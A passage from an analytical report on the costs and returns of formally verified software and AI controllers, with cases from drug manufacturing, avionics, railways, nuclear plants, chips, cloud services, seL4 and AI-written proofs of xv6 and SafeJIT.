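A bioreactor for antibodies is a tank, often of 2,000 to 20,000 litres, in which animal cells grow and release the drug for about two weeks. Simple controllers hold temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen close to fixed values. Operators add nutrients on a schedule and often measure the sugar level only once a day. The cells starve if there is too little sugar, while too much can alter the antibody or make the cells produce lactate, which slows their growth.

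Predictive control can replace a feeding schedule. The controller estimates the sugar level from probe readings, uses a model of the cells to predict the next hours or days, and adjusts the feed. In 2014, Craven, Whelan and Glennon used this method to hold the sugar level steady in a laboratory culture of mammalian cells. This is evidence that model-based control works, but it doesn't show that the method would get more product from a commercial tank. A British-Canadian project called BALANCE plans to go further. CPI, a British technology centre that will test the project's system, says the system will combine live sensor data with a computer model of the process to adjust conditions as the cells grow.

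A hypothetical plant starts 100 batches a year, which cost £2m each, and loses three. A better controller prevents one of those losses and raises the output of every batch by 5%. If the plant already meets demand, it can make the same amount of drug with about 94 batches and save about £11m a year. If patients are waiting for the drug and a batch sells for £20m, the extra output is worth about £118m a year. High margins therefore matter most when the plant can't meet demand. Even £11m a year would cover the £15m for a model and proof in the earlier company example in less than two years, though an uncertified predictive controller might earn much of the same money.

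The largest losses often have causes that the controller cannot affect. In 2009, a virus contaminated bioreactors at Genzyme's plant in Allston, Massachusetts. The company stopped production there and had to ration two drugs. Sales of one of them, Cerezyme, fell from about $1.24bn in 2008 to $793m in 2009, and in 2010 Genzyme agreed to pay $175m in a settlement with the FDA. A proof about how the controller manages feeding and oxygen would not have kept the virus out. An operator estimating avoided losses should therefore count only those that the controller could have prevented.

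### The Birmingham and AstraZeneca pilot

ARIA has funded a pilot project on biological drugs by the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists it as active from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027, 20 months beyond the end date in the 2024 call. That record gives no savings or performance figures, so the only basis for judging the project's value is the problem it addresses.

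Job adverts describe the work. One on Jobijoba was for a researcher to join the computer scientists Mirco Giacobbe and Leonardo Stella at Birmingham and develop mathematical models of drug manufacturing with formal safety specifications. Another was for a scientist to measure how a range of biological drugs degrade, so that the team could predict protein degradation and support shelf-life decisions.

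Shelf life suits formal verification because the specification is simple. Suppose no more than 5% of a protein may degrade before the expiry date. If the model shows that at most 0.2% degrades each month, the company can justify a shelf life of 24 months. If scientists are less sure and the model's limit has to be 0.3%, the company can justify only 16 months. The proof is trivial in both cases. The eight-month difference comes from how well scientists understand the protein, which only experiments can improve.

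According to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, ICH announced in November 2026 that it had adopted a revised guideline on stability testing, whose 2025 draft included an annex on modelling. If regulators accept predictions in place of some long-term testing, a company could launch a drug with a longer shelf life sooner. Regulators would presumably still want to see the measurements behind the model, whether or not it had a certificate.

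### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

European inspectors check drug factories against good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules on equipment, records and staff. *Annex 22*, a draft from the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, would add rules for AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, models that keep learning, models with random outputs and large language models should not be used for critical tasks.

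The consultation on draft Annex 22 closed in October 2025. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the text drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The EMA first hoped to finish it by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) put publication in early 2027.

The restrictions may change before then. Many respondents opposed a categorical ban and wanted rules based on the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing. The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and the first technical topic in the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how regulators could approve adaptive and probabilistic models. Drapeau argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that lifting the ban would make little difference to language models, because they would still struggle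 to meet the draft's requirements for independent test data and explanations.

The draft doesn't favour verified controllers. It covers only models trained on data, so a hand-written predictive controller falls under the older rules for computer systems. A frozen learned controller with a certificate has to pass the same tests as one without. A controller that keeps learning behind a shield can't be used for critical jobs, even if the safety proof holds whatever the controller learns. This ban removes one of the main reasons to use a shield, which is to let the controller improve without having to prove its safety again.

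Other clauses leave more room for proof. The company must measure the performance of the process it wants to replace and set the model's acceptance criteria at least that high. This measurement would give the company the baseline it needs to calculate a return. After any change to the model or process, the company must consider whether to test again and fully justify a decision not to. If retraining changed a network but left the shield and the process unchanged, the existing proof could be a large part of that justification.

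A case in the Pharmaceutical Online article shows the kind of error that a proof would miss. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an AI tool that sorted manufacturing problems by risk. The client had trained it at a sterile manufacturing site but also used it at a packaging site. There it rated every problem low or medium, including some that should have been high, because the words it relied on were missing. Each rating looked plausible to the staff who approved it, and the error appeared only when reviewers looked at several months of ratings together. A certificate for the sterile site would not have covered packaging, where the tool was working outside the conditions its developers had modelled.

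In April 2026, the US FDA applied its existing rules to AI in what BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* calls apparently the first cGMP warning letter to address AI explicitly. Purolea Cosmetics Lab had used AI to write specifications and production records without proper review. It had also failed to validate its process, and the FDA rejected its staff's explanation that the AI agent had never told them they had to. Manufacturers have to provide the evidence themselves, and a certificate could be part of it.

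### When the process changes

The best commercial argument for verified control in drug manufacturing may come from an older ICH guideline, Q8. Under Q8, a company can ask regulators to approve a design space, a range of operating conditions that it has shown will produce an acceptable drug. Moving within that range doesn't count as a change, but leaving it normally requires a new regulatory application. The design space is close to a ready-made specification for a controller. A controller that provably stayed inside it could adjust the feed for every batch without further approval.

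A conventional controller with fixed limits on each setting can do the same when the safe range for each setting doesn't depend on the others. The proof is more useful when one setting's safe range depends on several others, or when today's feed determines whether the batch will still be inside the range next week. Before paying for a proof, a company could check its own batch records to see how often these situations arise.

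Sceptics have a strong argument from biology. Dalrymple's programme asked for problems whose science is largely settled and whose important quantities are measurable. Cells can behave differently when a supplier changes an ingredient or production moves to a larger tank, and some of the relevant quantities are hard to measure while a batch is running. If such a change affects the world model, the company has to repeat experiments as well as the proof, and some changes also need approval in every country where it sells the drug. Retraining a shielded controller's network leaves the proof intact, but a new cell line may invalidate it. A factory that makes one antibody the same way for ten years would probably recover the cost, but a contract manufacturer that switches products every few months might spend more on revalidation than the controller saves.

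## Who pays for high assurance today, by law and by choice?

When ARIA launched Dalrymple's programme in 2024, it promised AI with the kind of safety assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Those industries and the railways have paid for high assurance for decades because regulators won't let them operate without it. Chip makers and cloud providers face no such rule, but some pay for proofs anyway. Their choices are a better guide to whether operators would adopt verified controllers voluntarily.

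### Aircraft software

Regulators in America and Europe accept DO-178C, a document from the American standards body RTCA, as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a system failed. The severity of that failure sets a Design Assurance Level from A to E, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how thorough the tests have to be.

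| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover | Lines of code per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision | 3–12 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision | 8–20 |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement | 15–40 |
| D | Inconvenience | 26 | No set amount of code | 25–64 |
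| E | None | 0 | Nothing | not given |

The last column comes from a cost estimate that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, published in 2009. The standard was then in an earlier edition, which used the same levels.

Test coverage explains part of the difference. Suppose the spoilers, panels that help an aircraft stop after landing, should open if the wheels are on the ground and either the brakes are on or the pilot has pulled a lever. Level B needs two tests of this decision, one in which the spoilers open and one in which they stay shut. At Level A, the tests must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. Level A also requires people who didn't do the original work to do more of the checking.

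At an illustrative rate of $800 per engineer per day, Eurocontrol's figures imply a cost of $67 to $267 per line at Level A and $20 to $53 at Level C. A Level A program of 100,000 lines would take roughly 40 to 150 person-years. Synopsys, which sells code-analysis tools, puts typical certification costs at $25 to $100 per line and says auditors' scrutiny can double that for the most critical code. The two sources' ranges overlap, but they may not count the same work, and Synopsys has a reason to make certification sound expensive.

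The extra cost of the top level is less certain. A line of Level A code costs about 1.7 to 2.7 times as much as a line of Level B code, according to Eurocontrol's ranges. Going from C to B roughly doubles the cost, so either step could be the larger. AFuzion, which trains avionics companies, calls it a myth that the largest increase comes between B and A. A Level A system has to be 100 times as reliable as a Level B system, but duplicated computers and independent channels can supply much of that reliability without more work on each line of code.

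A company can spend all this money without proving anything, because DO-178C lets it rely on reviews and tests. DO-333, the formal methods supplement that RTCA published alongside DO-178C in 2011, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method has to be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property could be false. Since test coverage can't measure a proof, the developer must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program has no dead code or unintended data flows. Some tests on the real hardware are still required. *Formal Methods in Industry*, a 2024 review by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, calls formal methods "expected and required" in safety-critical aerospace. That goes too far for ordinary avionics, where developers can still choose whether to use them.

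### Paris Métro Line 14

European railways use three related standards: EN 50126 for the whole system, EN 50128 for software (replaced by EN 50716 in 2023) and EN 50129 for the safety case. The strictest software requirements apply at safety integrity levels 3 and 4 (SIL 3 and SIL 4), where the accepted rate of dangerous failures is between one in 10 million hours and one in a billion hours. EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods at these levels, but a supplier can use something else if it can justify the choice.

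RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, turned to formal methods after a safety problem in the 1980s. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) recounts that a new train control system called SACEM behaved unsafely on the track after its supplier had finished validating it. A few experts then built a formal model of the existing code by hand. According to Bonvoisin's slides for the same talk, they found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system opened in 1989. RATP saw no unsafe behaviour from it in the next 26 years.

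In the 1990s RATP paid to turn one expert's approach, the B method, into an industrial tool, and required its supplier, Matra, to use it for the driverless Line 14. Engineers using the B method begin with an abstract description of the system and its safety rules, such as "no two trains are ever in the same section of track". They then add detail in steps until the description is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into code. At each step, the tool lists the small theorems, called proof obligations, that must be true for the new version to still meet the earlier requirements. One might be that if a train enters an empty section, the section then holds exactly one train. Software proves most of the obligations, and people help with the rest.

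*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014), a mailing-list post that collects published data, gives the effort for Line 14 and for a later shuttle at Roissy airport.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Project finished | 1998 | 2006 |
| Lines of generated code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
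| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Assuming 21 working days a month, each person dealt with about 15 of the hard obligations a day on both projects. Roissy took less effort because the software left people far fewer of these obligations. These figures exclude writing the models, which can take much more effort. For the Canarsie Line in New York, Mentré lists 28 person-months for formalising the requirements, then 9 each for refinement into code, for interactive proof and for functional testing. Formalising the requirements therefore took just over half of the total, and interactive proof about a sixth.

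Line 14's safety software needed no modification between the line's opening in 1998 and Bonvoisin's account in 2016. CLEARSY, which sells the B tool, reported in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software still protected the line as RATP extended it. It also quotes a RATP official who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". This excellent record is probably the field's best for a system of this size. SACEM had a similar record, though its proof was done after the code was written, so the benefit may come from careful formal scrutiny more than from any particular method.

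The repeat orders are better evidence of commercial value. After taking over Matra's transport business, Siemens used B for all the safety-critical software in its train control systems, including the one on the Canarsie Line. Its engineers wrote that B cost no more than conventional development, and less once they counted everything from specification to validation. Engineers also used B to analyse Alstom's U400 system, which ter Beek and colleagues say runs on about 100 metro lines.

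### What suppliers did when they had a choice

In the early 2000s, when RATP began to renew its older lines, European procurement rules stopped it from requiring B in its tenders, so it asked for B or another method with equivalent power to prove safety. Only Alstom and Siemens were using B at the time. Some other suppliers chose "semi-formal" tools, which generate code and run automatic checks but don't prove that the code is safe. EN 50128 allowed this, and those suppliers evidently didn't think a proof was worth its cost to them.

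RATP still wanted proofs, so it paid for them itself. It commissioned a tool that could prove properties of software written by other methods and gave it to two suppliers, Ansaldo and Thales. From 2010 its own staff also used proof to assess suppliers' finished software. According to Bonvoisin, they found unsafe bugs every time, in code that had already passed the supplier's validation.

The first use of this approach on a project cost about as much as conventional assessment, because engineers had to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Later changes were much cheaper to check. RATP estimated that replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. RATP has promoted these methods for decades, so the estimate may be generous, but it was spending its own money and kept using them.

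### Nuclear protection systems

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, runs on computers and shuts the reactor down when readings go outside safe limits. In UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a written answer from 1991, a minister told the House of Commons that the nuclear inspectorate would not let this software operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The reactor also had a secondary protection system that did not depend on computers, so British regulators did not rely on software alone to keep it safe.

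For the safety case, analysts used MALPAS, a tool developed by a British defence laboratory, to compare what each piece of code did with what its specification required. The program had roughly 100,000 lines, and its developers hadn't written it with such an analysis in mind. Operators have since bought the same kind of analysis for other plants. The Temelín plant in the Czech Republic used MALPAS, and Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* says the analysis for Britain's newest nuclear plant will be the largest formal proof yet completed with MALPAS.

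Tests cannot easily replace this work. Adelard, a consultancy that works with EDF, says nuclear control software from SIL 2 upwards may be allowed no more than one dangerous failure in 100 years. A company would need about 300 years of operation without a failure to show that by testing with 95% confidence. Running several copies at once shortens the wait, but every copy has to face realistic conditions. EDF therefore uses a commercial tool to prove that its most critical software has no run-time errors, such as a division by zero. MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace* reports 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines in a recent project. At that rate, a program the size of Sizewell B's would have seven. The figure comes from the company that sells the tool, and code without run-time errors can still do the wrong thing.

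Approval can take years even for a conventional digital system. Duke Energy applied in January 2008 to install digital protection at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, after withdrawing an earlier application, and the American regulator approved it in January 2010. Pacific Gas and Electric applied for its Diablo Canyon plant in October 2011 and received approval in December 2016, after it had announced that the plant would close. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the control and safety systems of a new reactor design, the EPR, were too closely connected. The designers added a backup that does not use computers to the British version.

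A wait like Diablo Canyon's could make the investment in the earlier example unprofitable. In that example, a company paid £15m for a model and proof and gained £4m a year after upkeep. If approval took five years and the company still retired the controller in year ten, the project would go from a gain of £15.9m to a loss of about £1.4m.

### Chips

In 1994 a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers when it divided, because a lookup table on the chip was missing five entries. Intel offered customers replacements and took a $475m charge. Formal proof then became a normal part of how it designed arithmetic circuits. In 2009 Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal verification had been the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions, and that they had dropped coverage-driven testing for that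 part.

That project took about 20 person-years, or $5m if a person-year costs $250,000. At that cost, the proof was worth buying if it reduced the chance of another $475m loss by a little over one percentage point. It also replaced some tests that Intel would otherwise have paid for. Ter Beek and colleagues estimate that more than half of the effort in designing a modern circuit goes into testing and formal verification.

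Processors are among the products best suited to formal proof. The rules of computer arithmetic are published and exact, and the maker sells millions of identical copies that it can hardly repair once they have shipped. But a proof covers only some of the ways a chip can fail. In 2011 a fault in a chipset for Intel's Sandy Bridge processors cost an estimated $700m. Intel traced it to a circuit that could degrade with age, a problem that a proof about the chip's logic would not have revealed.

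### Cloud computing

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage. Since 2011, its engineers have written models of their most critical designs in a mathematical language called TLA+, according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014). A model checker then explores every sequence of events that a small version of the design allows. It found three bugs in the design of DynamoDB, a database, and one of them took a sequence of 35 steps to appear. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a sequence before customers do. The paper also reports that engineers could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two or three weeks.

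Many AWS engineers found the specification language TLA+ hard to learn, so AWS turned to P, an existing language that looks more like ordinary programming, and has developed it since 2019. Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that AWS used P to remove several design bugs when it changed its S3 storage service so that customers always see the latest version of their data.

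Formal methods also made some of AWS's products faster. The machines that run the Aurora database have to exchange messages to agree on each transaction, which takes time. Engineers used a formal model to show that they could safely cut this from two round trips to one and a half. Another team rewrote part of an encryption routine for Amazon's own processors and proved that the new code was correct. The changes could raise throughput by up to 94%. Without the proof, engineers would probably have left such delicate code alone. Brooker and Desai describe the returns on this work as excellent, though they work at AWS and don't say what it cost.

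AWS uses formal methods by choice, and it reserves full proof for a small part of its code. Brooker and Desai say that full proof can be worth the significant investment at critical security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may see a customer's data. Elsewhere, AWS often relies on model checking, simulation and large numbers of random tests instead.

In October 2025 an outage that began with DynamoDB in AWS's largest region disrupted services around the world. In the online discussion *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Markus quotes Amazon's account that the part of DynamoDB its engineers had modelled was the core protocol that copies data between machines. Amazon traced the outage to a timing error in separate software that updates the service's internet addresses.

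### Proof in place of tests at Airbus

Airbus has to satisfy regulators whatever method it uses, but it turned to formal methods before DO-333 existed. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues at Airbus described how the company had replaced unit tests with proofs for parts of its critical software. In a unit test, an engineer runs a small function on some chosen inputs and checks the outputs. In a unit proof, the engineer writes down what the function must do for any permitted input, and a tool tries to prove that it always does. Woodcock et al. (2009), in *Verification & Formal Methods*, report that another tool, Astrée, automatically proved that the A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors, and also checked flight-control code for the A380.

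Proof has also made Airbus software faster. Level A developers have to show that the machine code on the aircraft does what the source program says, and many avoid compiler optimisations because they make the two harder to compare. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%. A flight computer has to finish each task before a deadline even in the worst case, so Airbus could use the spare time for more functions. As with the power lines in the balancing example, the guarantee makes money by letting the owner use more of what it has already paid for.

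### Why most firms do without

Ter Beek and colleagues summarise a survey that asked 130 experts in formal methods what keeps companies from using them. The most common answer, from 71.5%, was that engineers lack training. About two-thirds blamed academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, and the same share said the methods don't fit into industrial design. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) cites the same barriers and describes PROVERS, an American military research programme that aims to make the tools usable by ordinary developers.

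The same experts were optimistic about financial returns. Asked when formal methods pay for themselves, 58.5% chose the medium and long term, 15% said immediately and 12.3% said only in the long term. Only 2.3% saw no return. But these people have built careers on formal methods, and three of them have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The survey was unlikely to include managers who had tried a proof once and given up.

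*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses 29 of 30 interviews with people who prove programs correct. Ten participants raised costs and benefits when they discussed barriers to adoption, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Asked when verification is useful, 22 named how critical the software is, 11 said the requirements have to be clear, and eight mentioned how widely people use the code. Four said proofs suit code that doesn't change much, because engineers have to repair the proof after each change. Most participants were researchers, and 17 had helped to build the tools they used, which makes their doubts about cost somewhat more credible.

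Nobody seems to have good data on whether the investment pays. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one proper cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, and it concerns railways. The benefit is hard to measure partly because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, a bug that engineers find and fix never causes a failure. A finance director can see the cost of the proof in this year's budget but can't be sure that it prevented an accident.

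Use of formal methods is growing in some places. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) finds that industrial use of TLA+ has surged since 2015, especially among cloud companies, which mostly use it for early design and debugging. Surveys may also understate how widely formal methods are used. Miller, of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, argues in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that people often don't recognise successful tools as formal methods because they associate the name with early prototypes.

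### What compulsory spending reveals

Suppose a supplier expects to earn $60m from a flight computer and has to spend $20m to certify it. The supplier will pay, and would do so even if certification provided no assurance. Its spending shows that access to the market is worth at least $20m to it, but not what the supplier or its customers would pay for assurance if the law did not require it.

Companies' voluntary choices are therefore more informative, and many are discouraging. Avionics developers commonly isolate critical functions so that the rest of the software can stay at a cheaper assurance level, and I know of no sign that they routinely certify above the level they need. Railway suppliers that could avoid proof often did. RATP, Intel and AWS, however, paid for proof without being required to. Each stood to bear much of the cost of a failure itself and could spread the expense of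 proof over many trains, chips or customers.

The operations that Dalrymple's programme chose have some of these features. A grid operator or a drug factory can lose a lot from one mistake, but there is only one national grid, and a factory's process may be unlike any other. Their requirements are also harder to write down than the rules of arithmetic.

ARIA's comparison with nuclear power and aviation also needs care, because regulators in those industries demand evidence that the whole system is safe, and they have mostly accepted tests, reviews and independent backups as that evidence. A company that sells proofs to those industries can't count on the whole assurance budget, but it can compete for the part that a proof would replace.

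### Proof as a cheaper way in

Supporters of verified AI can answer that none of this matters if a valuable market requires certification. Operators don't have to value assurance for its own sake, as long as a proof makes certification cheaper. Airbus's unit proofs and RATP's lower validation workload are decent evidence that it can.

The direct saving may still be modest. At the upper end of Synopsys's range, 100,000 lines of the most critical code cost $20m. If half of that pays for validation, a 25% cut in validation costs, like RATP's, would save $2.5m. That wouldn't pay for the £15m model and proof in the earlier example, though it could pay for a much smaller one. The gain could be larger if the proof brought approval forward by a year. A product that earned $30m a year in profit would then bring in $30m sooner, but engineers can't promise that a regulator will read a novel proof faster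 than familiar test reports.

The comparison may be more favourable to proof for a learned controller, because ordinary testing is a poor route to approval. A neural network's code mostly performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input, so a few tests can cover all of it while revealing very little about the network's decisions. Europe's aviation regulator was still consulting on rules for machine learning in late 2025. If no amount of ordinary testing would get a learned controller approved, a proof that did would be worth the profit from using that controller, minus what a conventional controller would have earned.

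The shield from the reservoir example could make that proof much cheaper. Aviation already has an industry standard, ASTM F3269, for putting a trusted monitor around a complex function that nobody can fully certify. If the monitor, switching logic and backup controller came to 3,000 lines, they would cost about $0.8m at $267 per line, the highest Level A figure above, compared with $27m for a whole controller of 100,000 lines. The company could then retrain the network without recertifying it, provided the regulator accepted that the monitor alone could keep the system safe.

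Regulators in other industries may not offer that discount, and Europe's draft rules for drug factories would not.

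## What does a formal proof cost, and how far has AI lowered the price?

The aviation example used the cost of certification by testing for its 3,000 lines of monitor and backup code. The best-documented cost of a formal proof comes from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls what every other program can reach. In 2009 a team at the Australian laboratory NICTA finished a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code does what its specification requires.

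### The price of seL4 and CompCert

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the kernel at about 10,000 lines of C and its proof at about 480,000 lines. The team wrote the proof with a proof assistant, software that checks every step a person proposes. They spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it, and nine more on research into their tools.

Other totals range from 12 to 27 person-years, and they differ mostly because they count different things. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives the lowest total and a cost of $350 per line of code, which implies about $250,000 per person-year. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years including new tools and libraries, and thinks repeating the work would take fewer than ten. At $250,000 per person-year, 25 person-years would cost $6.25m, or about $720 a line.

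Trustworthy Systems compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. By that rule, a conventional evaluation of seL4 would have cost $8.7m and given less assurance. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, adds in microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that seL4 cost only two to three times as much per line as Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof. Both comparisons come from people with a stake in seL4. seL4 compares less well with avionics software, since its $350 a line is above the $267 at the top of the Level A range.

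CompCert, the verified compiler that Airbus tested, was cheaper. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA took three person-years to write it and prove it correct, according to Fisher and colleagues. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) breaks down its 42,000 lines into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for definitions of the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof. (ARIA's more recent figures are 100,000 lines and six person-years, presumably because the project kept growing.)

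Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 cost so much more. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source program does, but there is no such short definition for a microkernel. A compiler also works in separate passes, so Leroy could prove each one correct by itself, whereas the parts of a microkernel all depend on one another.

### How cost grows with size and change

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes research on seL4's proofs which found that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof, and that proof length rises with the square of the length of the statement. Together these findings imply that doubling a specification roughly quadruples the work. If engineers can split a specification into ten equal parts that don't interact, each part takes a hundredth of the effort and the whole takes a tenth. This is the reasoning behind LionsOS,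 the operating system that *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* describes. Its designers build it from small modules with simple specifications and rely on seL4 to keep the modules apart.

A proof also needs maintenance. When the seL4 team added a new way for programs to reply to messages, re-verification took about a person-year. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that proving confidentiality, meaning that one program can't learn another's secrets, took 40.7 person-months, including 18.5 spent revising the specification and repairing existing proofs. By 2023 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023).

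These costs bear out the people in Brugger and colleagues' interviews who said that proofs suit code that rarely changes.

### The helicopter test

The American military research agency DARPA tested whether such proofs would withstand real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with the documentation and source code of several vehicles. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

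Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, and after 16 months it had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They rewrote much of it in Ivory, a new language that rules out the memory errors attackers commonly exploit. They then proved a few properties of the whole system, including that the quadcopter drops any unauthenticated message, but they didn't prove all the code correct as the NICTA team had done with seL4. The hackers had another six weeks to attack the quadcopter and didn't get in.

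In the next phase, Boeing engineers applied the approach to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. They used seL4 to separate the critical software from a second area running Linux, whose software they didn't verify. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux area, but they couldn't break out of it or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

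Fisher and colleagues managed the programme, so they have reason to present it well. Six weeks without a successful attack does not prove the system secure, and hardware attacks were out of scope. But the result is strong evidence that a small proven component can contain a large unproven one. The shield saves money in the same way, by containing a learned controller that is not itself proven.

### Two proofs written by AI

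Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT kept the most detailed record of producing an AI-written proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how they used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The proof covers the compiled program as it runs on several processor cores and through power failures and restarts. Over 102 days, the AI agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of specification and proof, and the two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

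They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for some cloud computers. The subscription price probably understates the value of the computing. Claude read 174.3 billion tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies measure use), of which 171.8 billion were repeats held in a cache, and wrote 235 million. At illustrative prices of $0.50 per million cached tokens, $5 per million other input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this would cost about $104,000.

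The researchers' time also cost money. If both had worked on nothing else for the 102 days, that would be 0.56 person-years, or $140,000 at seL4's implied rate. The total would then be about $244,000, or $37 a line, roughly a tenth of seL4's $350. The comparison favors AI in some ways, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts on operating systems, and their proof doesn't establish confidentiality or show that programs keep making progress. It also works against AI, because the pair had to verify code that nobody had designed for verification, which Fisher and colleagues advise against trying at all.

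*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a faster project, which took four weeks. Working alone at Microsoft Research, Ebner guided AI agents as they wrote a small JavaScript engine and a proof that no program can make it crash. The engine translates JavaScript into machine code as the program runs, and mistakes in this step often let attackers into web browsers.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Human effort | What the proof establishes |
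|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | The C code meets its full specification |
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 3 person-years, including the compiler | Compiled programs behave as their source does |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,270,000, including specifications | Two people over 102 days | The kernel keeps its internal rules, and several commands give the right output |
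| SafeJIT | 6,500 | 485,000 | One person for four weeks, including the engine | The engine never crashes |

SafeJIT's proof is about as long as seL4's original one, but its guarantee is much weaker, because an engine that never crashes can still compute the wrong answer. Ebner hadn't yet released the proof when he published his account, so outsiders couldn't run the checker on it. His employer sells AI coding tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have published their whole proof, so their work is better evidence, although the time and token counts come from their own records.

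### Success rates and prices per theorem

Experts led both projects, but benchmarks show what AI models can do with less help. A May 2026 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme cites a 2025 test by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of each proof automatically. The rates were 44% in Verus, which works with the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, the proof assistant that Ebner used. The models received finished specifications, so these rates don't measure whether AI can work out what to prove.

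*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests models on a task closer to ordinary work, fixing real software faults and proving the result. In two of its settings, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 389,000 and 517,000 input tokens per fault resolved. Even at $5 per million tokens with no caching, that input would cost less than $3 per fault. When the model already chose to use a verification tool, requiring a proof changed its success rate by about one percentage point and barely changed its cost.

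Proving a single theorem can cost very little. In its own tests, *VERITAS* (2026) proved about as many theorems with a short search costing $0.24 to $0.42 as a rival method did at $2.50 to $2.90. *AIProver* (2026), which translates research mathematics into a form that a computer can check, reports graphics processor costs of $0.32 per attempt, plus charges for a commercial AI model.

A proof costs more than a single attempt because some attempts fail. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a proof costs c/p on average, so at $0.32 per attempt and one success in 100, a proof costs $32. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, with 100 attempts each. Some produced no valid proof, so their cost per proof can't be calculated, however little they cost to run. One model from DeepSeek succeeded once. Cheap proofs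 therefore depend on the best models, which an operator would be buying from a few companies that can change their prices.

### The costs that fall

Proof search has become much cheaper, and so has proof repair, which may matter more to an operator. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Each new version shifted addresses throughout the compiled program and broke many of the proofs that mentioned them. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts.

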